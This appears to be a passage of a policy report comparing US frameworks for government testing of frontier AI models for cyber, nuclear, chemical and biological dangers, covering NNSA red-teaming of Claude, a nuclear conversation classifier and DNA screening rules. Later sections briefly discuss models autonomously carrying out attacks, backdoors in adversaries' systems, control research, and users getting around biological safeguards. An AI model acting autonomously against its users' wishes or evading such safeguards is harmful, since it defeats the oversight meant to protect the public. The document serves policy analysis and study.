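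Critics can fairly object that testing under the order is voluntary, but it was also voluntary under NSM-25. If anything, companies now have more reason to cooperate. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it broadly.

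The think tank also argues that the Commerce Department's action contradicts the order's disclaimer about licensing. In the narrow legal sense it doesn't, because the disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section of the order to create a licence, and the department relied on export control law. The think tank's objection is stronger in practical terms, because a company cannot look up the standard its model would have to meet.

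Secrecy is a more serious objection. The NSA's tests were always going to be secret, and a public benchmark would help developers train models to pass it, but neither point explains why the rules for handing over a model are private too. Trump's order also has no equivalent of the yearly report to the President. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for strengthening the order, argues that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", which is most of what the public has to go on for the cyber tests.

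The clearest loss is the limit to one hazard, which narrows the testing programme as a whole but does not weaken cyber testing. A month of access would be long enough to test a model on pathogens or nuclear materials as well as computer networks, but the order does not require the agencies to do so. Most of the government's weapons scientists also work outside the Treasury and the NSA, two of the order's three lead agencies.

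It is also unclear how much testing the new framework has produced. Kosiba did not name any company that had given the NSA an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that "access" might mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a copy running on a classified network. The best later evidence is an official's remark, during the September dispute over British testers, that American testing already came first for every new frontier model. The remark suggests that tests were happening, but it does not show which agency ran them or whether anyone used the August framework.

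The government probably has better early access to models with dangerous hacking skills than it did in 2024, and more people in power probably want to know the test results. However, its obligations to tell developers what is wrong with a model are weaker, and it has no publicly known obligation to tell the President how good the tests are.

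## Tests for nuclear and radiological risk

Biden's memorandum put the AI Safety Institute in charge of unclassified testing for every danger except nuclear risk, which it assigned to the Energy Department. The department was to work mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal and oversees the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The NNSA had already been testing Anthropic's models since April 2024, six months before Biden signed the memorandum.

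### Why the Energy Department had the lead

Biden did not explain the exception, but the law on nuclear secrets is probably the main reason for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of the uranium and plutonium inside them. Officials must classify other government information to make it secret, but they treat restricted data as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from published books.

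Testers without access to restricted data cannot reliably grade a model's answers about weapons design. When OpenAI evaluated its o1 model, it used no restricted data or classified information, so it could not assess certain steps of weapons development. The company believed that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, but it said that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department.

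A model might also produce restricted data itself by combining published facts. The record of a test that drew out such data could be a nuclear secret, and the testers would need a lawful place to store it.

The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because building one requires little secret knowledge of physics. The useful secrets are more likely to be about threats, such as what smugglers have tried to steal and how.

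### The task step by step

The memorandum gave the Energy Department until 21 February 2025 to develop its testing capability. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use restricted data. It had to create automated evaluations and update them regularly, so that it could question each new model at length without taking up the time of scarce weapons experts. It also had to develop an interface for people to red-team models directly and look for dangers that a fixed set of questions would miss.

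It also needed "technical and legal tooling" for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the main difficulty is getting it safely onto a secret network. A proprietary model is harder because its weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns, and the company and the government have to agree on who can copy them, who sees the results and what happens to the model afterwards. Without such agreements, the NNSA could have few models to test.

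The NNSA had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation of a model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and capabilities. The 30 days began when the model became available at the right level of classification, so months of negotiation over access would not have counted. The department could have met its April 2025 deadline by testing a model that the public was already using.

The memorandum also asked for tests of fine-tuned models where appropriate. Few other places could do these tests thoroughly, because a model that testers retrained on restricted data would itself have to be kept secret.

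The last step was a yearly assessment for the President, first due on 21 July 2025. It had to summarise every nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months, recommend any corrective action and state whether the testing methods were adequate. Corrective action could include steps to prevent disclosure of restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act. It is unclear how that law would apply to a commercial model that worked out a weapons secret by itself.

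### The plan's change of lead

The 2025 AI Action Plan has no separate nuclear task. It covers nuclear weapons only through its general recommendation that the testing institute lead evaluations with help from expert agencies. If officials followed this literally, the institute would lead testing for the one hazard from which Biden had excluded it, and the NNSA would assist.

With a single lead, a company could deal with one office about all the dangers in its model, and that office could compare results across hazards. But the institute would still need the NNSA's cleared staff and restricted data to grade the nuclear tests. The NNSA would do much the same work, while the institute, a small office in another department that cannot give the NNSA orders, would be responsible for getting it done. Nuclear testing could then lapse without any agency having failed to do its own job.

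The institute's other instructions make that more likely. Lutnick's June 2025 list of duties does not mention nuclear weapons among its examples of risks. The institute's staff could reasonably have assumed that the Energy Department was still handling those risks. Legally they would have been right, because the plan's recommendation could not cancel NSM-25. Since Trump repealed the memorandum in June 2026, no public presidential order has given the job to anyone.

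### The NNSA's tests of Claude

The best public evidence of testing AI models for nuclear risk comes from the NNSA's work with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unveiled in June 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

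By the time Biden signed NSM-25, the NNSA had a secure place to test, a way to bring in a proprietary model, and experts to question it. Under the memorandum, the NNSA was to turn a pilot with one company into a permanent service for many models. Public accounts of the pilot describe human red-teaming but don't indicate that the NNSA had built the automated evaluations or tested fine-tuned versions of Claude.

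Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests. Axios also wondered whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one did at first, and in August 2025, a month after the plan appeared, Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* said the company was still working with the NNSA on evaluations.

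### The nuclear classifier

In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, that it had developed with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The classifier separates concerning conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compared it to a spam filter.

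After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a security classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and they built a classifier from it.

Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on artificial examples. Anthropic started with sample prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

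In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Because every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, the 3.8% of all prompts that it got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of concerning ones that it missed, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 in total, the classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 concerning prompts and correctly passed about 80 harmless ones.

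Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time. A 1% error rate would still matter a lot, because most people who ask about nuclear subjects have innocent reasons. If 100 of every 100,000 such conversations were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Axios reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier, which may have inflated its score.

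Anthropic then tried the classifier on some real Claude traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish error rates for this trial.

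Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a background in nuclear safety. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf's argument is that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

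A model might do more with public information than the argument implies, since it can combine facts and correct a user's mistakes. A classifier could also help identify people who are trying to build a weapon, even if Claude lacks the knowledge to help them. But outsiders cannot easily dismiss Khlaaf's doubt, because the NNSA's findings on Claude's knowledge are secret.

The classifier monitors conversations and does not measure what a model can do, so it cannot replace the tests that Biden ordered. It does show one of the intended benefits of those tests, since the developer added a safeguard after government experts examined a model. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could copy it. The forum has its own group on nuclear risk, described in *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, but releases material only after careful expert review because publications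 on this subject could themselves be dangerous. Other developers may therefore have adopted similar safeguards without much publicity.

### The government's break with Anthropic

The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic became uncertain on 27 February 2026, when the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Trump allowed six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). The department does not appear to have published the outcome.

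If applied strictly, the order would also have stopped the red-teaming, because testing Claude requires running it. Other agencies evidently found a way to continue. The National Security Agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos by May, and the testing institute examined one of the company's new models in June. The NNSA may also have continued, but the dispute showed how fragile its arrangement was, because the President had told it to drop the only company publicly known to have given it models for nuclear danger testing.

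The evaluations may have ended before the dispute. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership*, a statement about scientific work with the Energy Department, listed the classifier among "past projects". This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could have finished the classifier while the NNSA kept testing the company's models.

### AI in the weapons laboratories' own work

The Energy Department's newer announcements about AI are mostly about using it as a tool. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* describes making Claude available to about 10,000 people at the laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it developed with the help of AI. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Trump's plan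 and a 2025 budget law formalised the push for laboratories to work with frontier AI companies.

Laboratory staff sometimes also use "testing" to mean checking whether a model helps with their research. Anthropic said researchers at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam would test Claude on real problems from their own fields, to see whether it could help a scientist plan an experiment or write code. A risk test would measure how much it could help an unauthorized person build a weapon. The results may be related, but a professional weapons designer has data, materials and colleagues that a terrorist lacks, so a model could be useful to the designer and nearly useless to the terrorist.

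Still, some of this work provides what Biden wanted for testing. In August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3 and said that researchers at all the NNSA laboratories share the machine. OpenAI and the government had therefore found a way to get a proprietary model into a classified facility, at least for o3.

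In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, that is the first authorised to process secret restricted data across the whole nuclear weapons enterprise. The agency intends to use it for product development, simulation, data analysis and its part in the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for using AI in science. The announcement does not mention testing AI models for danger, but the system could probably support such tests, so the NNSA is likely to have better facilities for them than it had in 2024.

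In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it expected its partnership to lead to broader safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and offered advice from researchers with security clearances. Its earlier evaluation study with Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) concerned biology. OpenAI's expectation does not show that nuclear tests followed, and there does not appear to be a public account of the NNSA testing any OpenAI model for nuclear danger.

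### The assessments for the President

Public sources also do not show whether the Energy Department delivered its first yearly assessment in July 2025. There seems to have been no public announcement, but the findings would almost certainly have been classified. Trump repealed the requirement before a second assessment was due.

Outsiders also do not know whether any Claude model seriously concerned the NNSA's testers, how many models the testers have examined since the pilot, or whether they have tested any after fine-tuning. The department may have done this further testing in secret, or it may have let the work lapse after the dispute with Anthropic.

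## Tests for chemical and biological risk

To keep AI from helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, a government can test what models could teach or design, and then ask developers for safeguards. It can also control the physical steps that turn a design into a weapon, such as buying DNA. In its *Public Comment Response to RFI*, which advised the White House before the plan, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, called DNA synthesis a key bottleneck between digital designs and biological reality.

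Biden's memorandum dealt mostly with AI models, while two of the plan's three biosecurity actions deal with orders for DNA and RNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the memorandum's biological tasks, largely in their original wording. Melissa Hopkins annotated the plan for the same center and pointed out which provisions matched the center's own advice.

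### Unclassified tests of general-purpose models

The memorandum ordered the AI Safety Institute to test two unreleased models, including checking whether they could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. Testers can do much of this without secret information, because most biology and chemistry is published and they can test models on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

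Testers want to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what someone can do. As in cyber tests, they can compare people working with and without the model, here on a harmless laboratory exercise. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, asked what framework experts would use to compare biological risk with and without AI tools. The comparison is difficult because a user can fail in the laboratory even when the model's written answer is correct.

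The plan kept the substance of this task by recommending that the institute evaluate frontier models. It omitted the guidance for developers on measuring such capabilities themselves. The plan also called for recruiting "leading AI researchers", and Hopkins urged agencies to look for people who know biology as well. The institute's published test of OpenAI's o1 covered biology, but the institute does not appear to have published a chemical weapons result for any model.

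### Classified tests and the risk of seeming to build weapons

Biden set a deadline for the Energy Department's first nuclear evaluations. He also ordered agencies to prepare for classified chemical and biological tests, but set no deadline for completing any.

Under the memorandum, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute had until 22 May 2025 to write a roadmap. They had to consider which tests to run and in what order, how to protect secret information, how to keep the work going, and how to prevent others from misreading the tests as "offensive capability development".

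That last problem comes from the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes but has no inspectors, so other governments have to guess the purpose of a secret project. Government scientists who ask a model to plan an attack, and then check whether the plan would work, could appear to be designing a weapon, especially if they tried any of the steps in a laboratory. Biden left the choice of safeguards to the roadmap.

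The Energy Department also had until 21 July 2025 to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run classified tests. Homeland Security would advise on whether proposed tests were feasible and what the results meant. The Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory had already worked with OpenAI on evaluating biological risks.

No roadmap or pilot project seems to have become public, though the roadmap was meant only for the national security adviser. The AI Action Plan came out two days after the pilot's deadline and mentions neither. It calls for the institute and national security agencies to build evaluations together, which could include classified biological ones. But since Trump repealed the memorandum, no public order has made anyone responsible for the treaty problem, and the institute's unclassified testers are poorly placed to solve it.

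### Models trained on biological data

The language models behind chatbots learn mainly from text, while specialised biological models learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences. Scientists use biological models to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Hopkins argues that language models mostly increase the number of people who could make a known weapon, while some biological models could also make weapons more harmful. The distinction is becoming less clear because language models can now operate biological ones.

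When Hopkins wrote, the largest such model was Evo 2, released in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had set a reporting threshold of 10²³ calculations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Evo 2's training used more than 20 times the biological threshold, but Trump had revoked the order a month before the model's release.

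NSM-25 did not clearly require tests of models like Evo 2 either, because its definition of a frontier model covers only general-purpose systems. Hopkins thought the institute should test a very small number of biological models. The institute could choose them by their training data, computing power and ability to work with other models, and then offer their developers an evaluation.

Biden's actual orders for this field were softer. Agencies that release their own biological or chemical models had to follow the institute's safety guidance where feasible. NIST does not appear to have finished that guidance, so the duty probably never took effect. The National Science Foundation had until April 2025 to try to convene universities and publishers to develop voluntary standards for publishing computational models and data that someone could misuse. There is no public sign of the standards. White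 House offices had until April 2026 to write guidance on the benefits and risks of *in silico* (computer-based) research.

The *in silico* guidance was supposed to draw on a 2024 policy for overseeing risky research on pathogens. Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the policy.

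HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) announced the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The policy applies when scientists propose to make such an agent from a computer design, but it does not prohibit the computer work itself, including developing models, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

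The July policy also suggests that journals consider extra review for papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. This only slightly resembles the National Science Foundation's task, which concerned computational models and data sets.

Under the White House's high-risk life sciences policy, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements", but the policy sets no deadline and gives no instruction to test anything. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates this by reporting that a new oversight body would review how researchers use AI in biology.

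Trump's advisers also wanted more and better data for training biological models. The plan recommends data quality standards and suggests exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. Hopkins saw benefits for medicine but recommended considering both exceptions for pathogens that could cause epidemics and controlled access to the most sensitive data. The sequencing recommendation covers "all biological domains" and makes no exception for such pathogens.

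### How suppliers screen DNA and RNA orders

Most laboratories order custom DNA and RNA from companies, though some make their own on a benchtop synthesizer. In nucleic acid synthesis screening, a supplier compares each requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If one matches, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the request has a legitimate purpose. This customer check matters as much as the sequence check because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

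American policy on screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden made it a condition of funding. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued by the White House science office that April under Executive Order 14110, presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. Under the framework, recipients of federal life sciences money had to buy from suppliers that followed its rules. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained, suppliers had six duties:

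- state that they followed the framework;
- screen orders for sequences of concern;
- check customers who ordered such sequences;
- report orders that might be illegitimate;
- keep records;
- protect their computers and data.

The statement was weak because a supplier could post it on its own website, or give it to the customer and the funding agency, without an independent test of its screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this had allowed dangerous gaps, and recommended audits and red-teaming of suppliers' checks on sequences and customers. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, Mackelprang (2025) also wanted suppliers to pass an outside assessment by January 2026.

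### Executive Order 14292 and the plan

Parts of the screening framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order is mainly about gain-of-function research, but it also gave the science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*).

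In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed the prospect of stronger screening but feared that other parts of the order would stop valuable research. In March, Hopkins (2025) had advised the administration to preserve and reaffirm the existing framework.

The AI Action Plan came out eleven days before the August deadline. In its biosecurity section, the plan warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens, and it called for enforcement of the screening rule in place of "voluntary attestation". The call for enforcement went well beyond Biden's framework but added little to Trump's own policy. Hopkins noted that the provision mirrored Executive Order 14292, which already bound agencies.

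The plan's more original contribution was the system for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Biden's framework had not fully solved the problem of buyers splitting a dangerous order among companies. Hopkins proposed that NIST appoint an independent body to collect suppliers' reports in a database and look for split orders. Suppliers would not see each other's orders, which would protect customers' privacy and trade secrets. Hopkins thought the database would probably need money from Congress.

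### The screening policy of November 2026

The August 2025 deadline passed without a new framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page on the health department's website, said that agencies would revise or replace the old one. It was unclear whether the old rules still applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* said Trump's order had countermanded them, although an instruction to replace a policy does not necessarily suspend it. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the science office in a letter whether a replacement existed.

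The new US DNA screening policy appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* put the delay at 15 months. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length with systems NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

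NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and red-team both screening systems and suppliers. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). New benchtop synthesis machines must block any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

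This is the enforcement the plan asked for. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in the journal Science, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and will not be fully in force until October 2027. NIST must do much of the work quickly, but its duties depend on available funding, and Endy was unsure the money would come.

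The new policy does not clearly include the plan's data-sharing system. Screening systems will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. These reports could help investigators connect suspicious purchases, but only if some part of the purchase looks suspicious. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who broadly welcomed the policy, told Science that someone could still split an order among suppliers.

Private laboratories that take no federal money are also outside the rule. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, in a letter announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).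 Both chambers have bipartisan bills, and NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

Screening has had unusually broad support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its political momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support for legal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. No comparable group of companies asked for the tasks on specialised models.

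### Where the plan is stronger and weaker

The two Johns Hopkins summaries clearly show the shift in emphasis. The one on the memorandum lists only biological tasks, so the table below does too.

| Subject | Memorandum, from the 2024 summary | Plan, from the 2025 guide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Tests of at least two before release; guidance for developers | Institute evaluates models with developers and expert agencies | Some testing known; few public results |
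| Classified biological tests | Roadmap, pilot project and Homeland Security advice | Institute and security agencies build evaluations; classified tests not specified | No public roadmap or pilot |
| Specialised biological models | Guidance for agencies' own models; publishing standards; guidance on computer research | Better data for training models; no tests specified | Group to monitor AI and biology |
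| DNA and RNA orders | Development of screening algorithms | Enforced funding condition; data sharing between suppliers | Enforceable policy issued, not fully in force |
| Automated laboratories that take outside orders | Tools for screening orders | No equivalent among the biosecurity actions | No equivalent in the November policy |

On synthesis, the plan is clearly stronger than the memorandum, but comparing only these two documents overstates how much the plan changed. The memorandum didn't need to repeat Biden's funding rule because the 2024 framework already contained it. The plan added enforcement and data sharing to that rule. Enforcement has since become policy, which is a substantial improvement, though it came after 18 months of uncertainty about the old framework.

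The plan is also weaker on specialised biological models, but the loss is smaller than one would assume from counting the missing tasks. The 2024 tasks covered voluntary standards and guidance, and none required a developer to submit a model such as Evo 2 for testing. If agencies had carried them out, officials would at least have had to decide which biological models and data were too dangerous to publish freely. If anyone is now responsible for that decision, it is a monitoring group with no published deadline.

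Johns Hopkins is not a neutral judge of the plan, because it praised several parts, including the screening rule, as its center's own main recommendations. Its praise for the screening rule is still credible, because NTI and ARI had also called for stronger rules.

Both documents give chemical weapons less attention than biological ones. The memorandum names them in the institute's tests, the roadmap and the pilot. The plan mentions them among the risks the institute should evaluate, but has no chemical counterpart to its biosecurity section. Neither document proposes a check on chemical purchases comparable to DNA screening.

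### A testing order for cyber alone

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on testing, covers only cyberattacks. Trump repealed the memorandum three days after signing that order. The main public instructions to test models for biological and chemical dangers are now the plan's recommendation and Lutnick's list of duties for the institute.

A fairly innocent explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos had just found thousands of software flaws, and officials had no equally public demonstration in biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone would still have to make and test an AI-generated biological design to learn whether it worked. The general-purpose models that are best at hacking are also likely to be among the best at biology, so officials could test for both while they have early access.

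This explanation doesn't work for specialised biological models, because a model that only designs proteins could never cross the order's cyber threshold, however dangerous its designs were.

The administration's biological policies mostly apply at the physical step instead. The July 2026 research policy applies once a scientist proposes to make a dangerous organism, and the November screening policy applies once someone orders DNA. The Congressional Research Service notes that the screening policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. Controlling the physical step is sensible because a design does no harm until someone makes it. But NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss some dangerous sequences designed by AI. Tests of biological models could help NIST find and close those gaps.

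For now, AI companies do much of the testing that outsiders know about. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 for assessing chemical, biological and other risks, and it has offered up to $50,000 for jailbreaks that defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Anthropic proposed in June that developers test their models for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. In September it reported that some working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, though it did not claim that they meant harm.

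Early testing may also be more useful in biology than in cyber. A few weeks' warning gives companies time to repair their software, but biological defences take far longer than 30 days to build. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that the country should spend more on two of them, vaccines and hospital preparedness. The quickest response to an alarming biological result would usually be to change the model or delay its release. Biden's memorandum supported that response by directing the institute to give developers its findings before release. No public order now requires this for biology or chemistry.

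## What the change from safety to security removed and added

The National Security Memorandum and the AI Action Plan both call for the government to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Section 3.3 of the memorandum also covers models that act on their own, accidents, harassment and civil rights violations. The plan leaves these out of its evaluation section and adds foreign models, hidden sabotage and foreign influence. This change is usually described as a move from "safety" to "security", though the memorandum contained plenty of both.

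### The two statements of risk

Section 3.3 of the memorandum opens by warning of "significant safety, security, and trustworthiness risks, including those stemming from deliberate misuse and accidents". The equivalent passage in the Action Plan warns of "novel national security risks in the near future" and gives cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities" as examples. The word "safety" does not appear in the plan's evaluation section.

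Biden's sentence covers almost any harm that an AI system might cause, intended or not. If a popular chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice, that would be a safety risk under the memorandum, but probably not a national security risk under the plan.

Biden's testing orders were much narrower than that opening sentence. The institute had to test two models by April 2025 for "capabilities that might pose a threat to national security", wording that would fit easily in the plan. The part of the memorandum just before section 3.3 deals entirely with foreign spying and sabotage. Intelligence officials had to list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt the AI supply chain, and the committee that reviews foreign investment had to consider whether a deal would expose secret training techniques. Biden's memorandum therefore already used the security label, and Trump's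 advisers mostly dropped the words "safety" and "trustworthiness" that had appeared beside it.

Work on the dangers that appear on both lists also continued after the vocabulary changed. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it was the first benchmark to come out of the company's work with the institute.

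### Models that act on their own

The memorandum directed the institute to test whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and whether it could automate the building and release of other dangerous models. For example, a model that could retrain a freely available model to write malware, and then run copies of it, could supply hacking tools to people without the skill to do any of this themselves.

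Neither test appears in the plan's evaluation section. The closest wording, "backdoors and other malicious behavior", applies only to adversaries' AI systems. The section doesn't mention American models that misbehave on their own, although the institute could reasonably count them among the "national security risks" it was supposed to evaluate.

The plan's research programme on interpretability, control and robustness is the best evidence that autonomy did not disappear entirely. Trump's advisers argued that if engineers cannot explain a model's answers, they will struggle to predict what it will do, and the armed forces will struggle to use it where lives are at stake. They also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws. ARI described this research as central to the plan, which seems overstated because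 it accounts for only three of more than 90 actions, none with a budget.

Such research could make it possible to detect from a model's internal workings that it is pursuing something its user did not ask for, and to stop it with a control system. But the research is separate from Biden's autonomy testing. The memorandum called for those tests and also directed eight agencies to prioritise AI safety research, with interpretability as one possible subject. Research can also take years, while officials can test a model that is due for release next month.

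The plan's introduction promises more broadly to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could easily include autonomy. But no recommended action is devoted to unforeseen risks, and Lutnick's instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" discourages such work. The plan does say that agencies should update their evaluations "as necessary", so the institute could still add new tests.

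In practice, testers continued part of the autonomy work in their cyber tests. The clearest example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes put Kimi K3 in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

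The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the exercise had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The exercise was a good test of whether a model can carry out an attack without human help, but it did not test whether a model would start an attack that nobody had requested, the possibility that worries many safety researchers most.

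There is less public evidence of the other half of Biden's autonomy testing, which covered AI models' ability to develop other AI models. The institute's 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 included AI development. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but none covered training or improving AI models. The institute may still run such tests on American models without publishing them, but no public instruction now mentions the subject.

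### Accidents, harassment and civil rights

The plan moves accidents to its section on incident response, which aims to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail. NIST would work with industry on standards for response teams, and Homeland Security's cyber agency would revise its playbooks to cover AI. If an AI system that balanced the load on an electricity grid malfunctioned, these teams would help restore power, but they would not have tested the system beforehand.

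That is a loss on paper, but I would be wrong to call it a large one in testing terms.

The dangers that Biden's memorandum listed for the two-model test did not include accidental failures. The plan's research on robustness partly overlaps with the memorandum's research on reliability.

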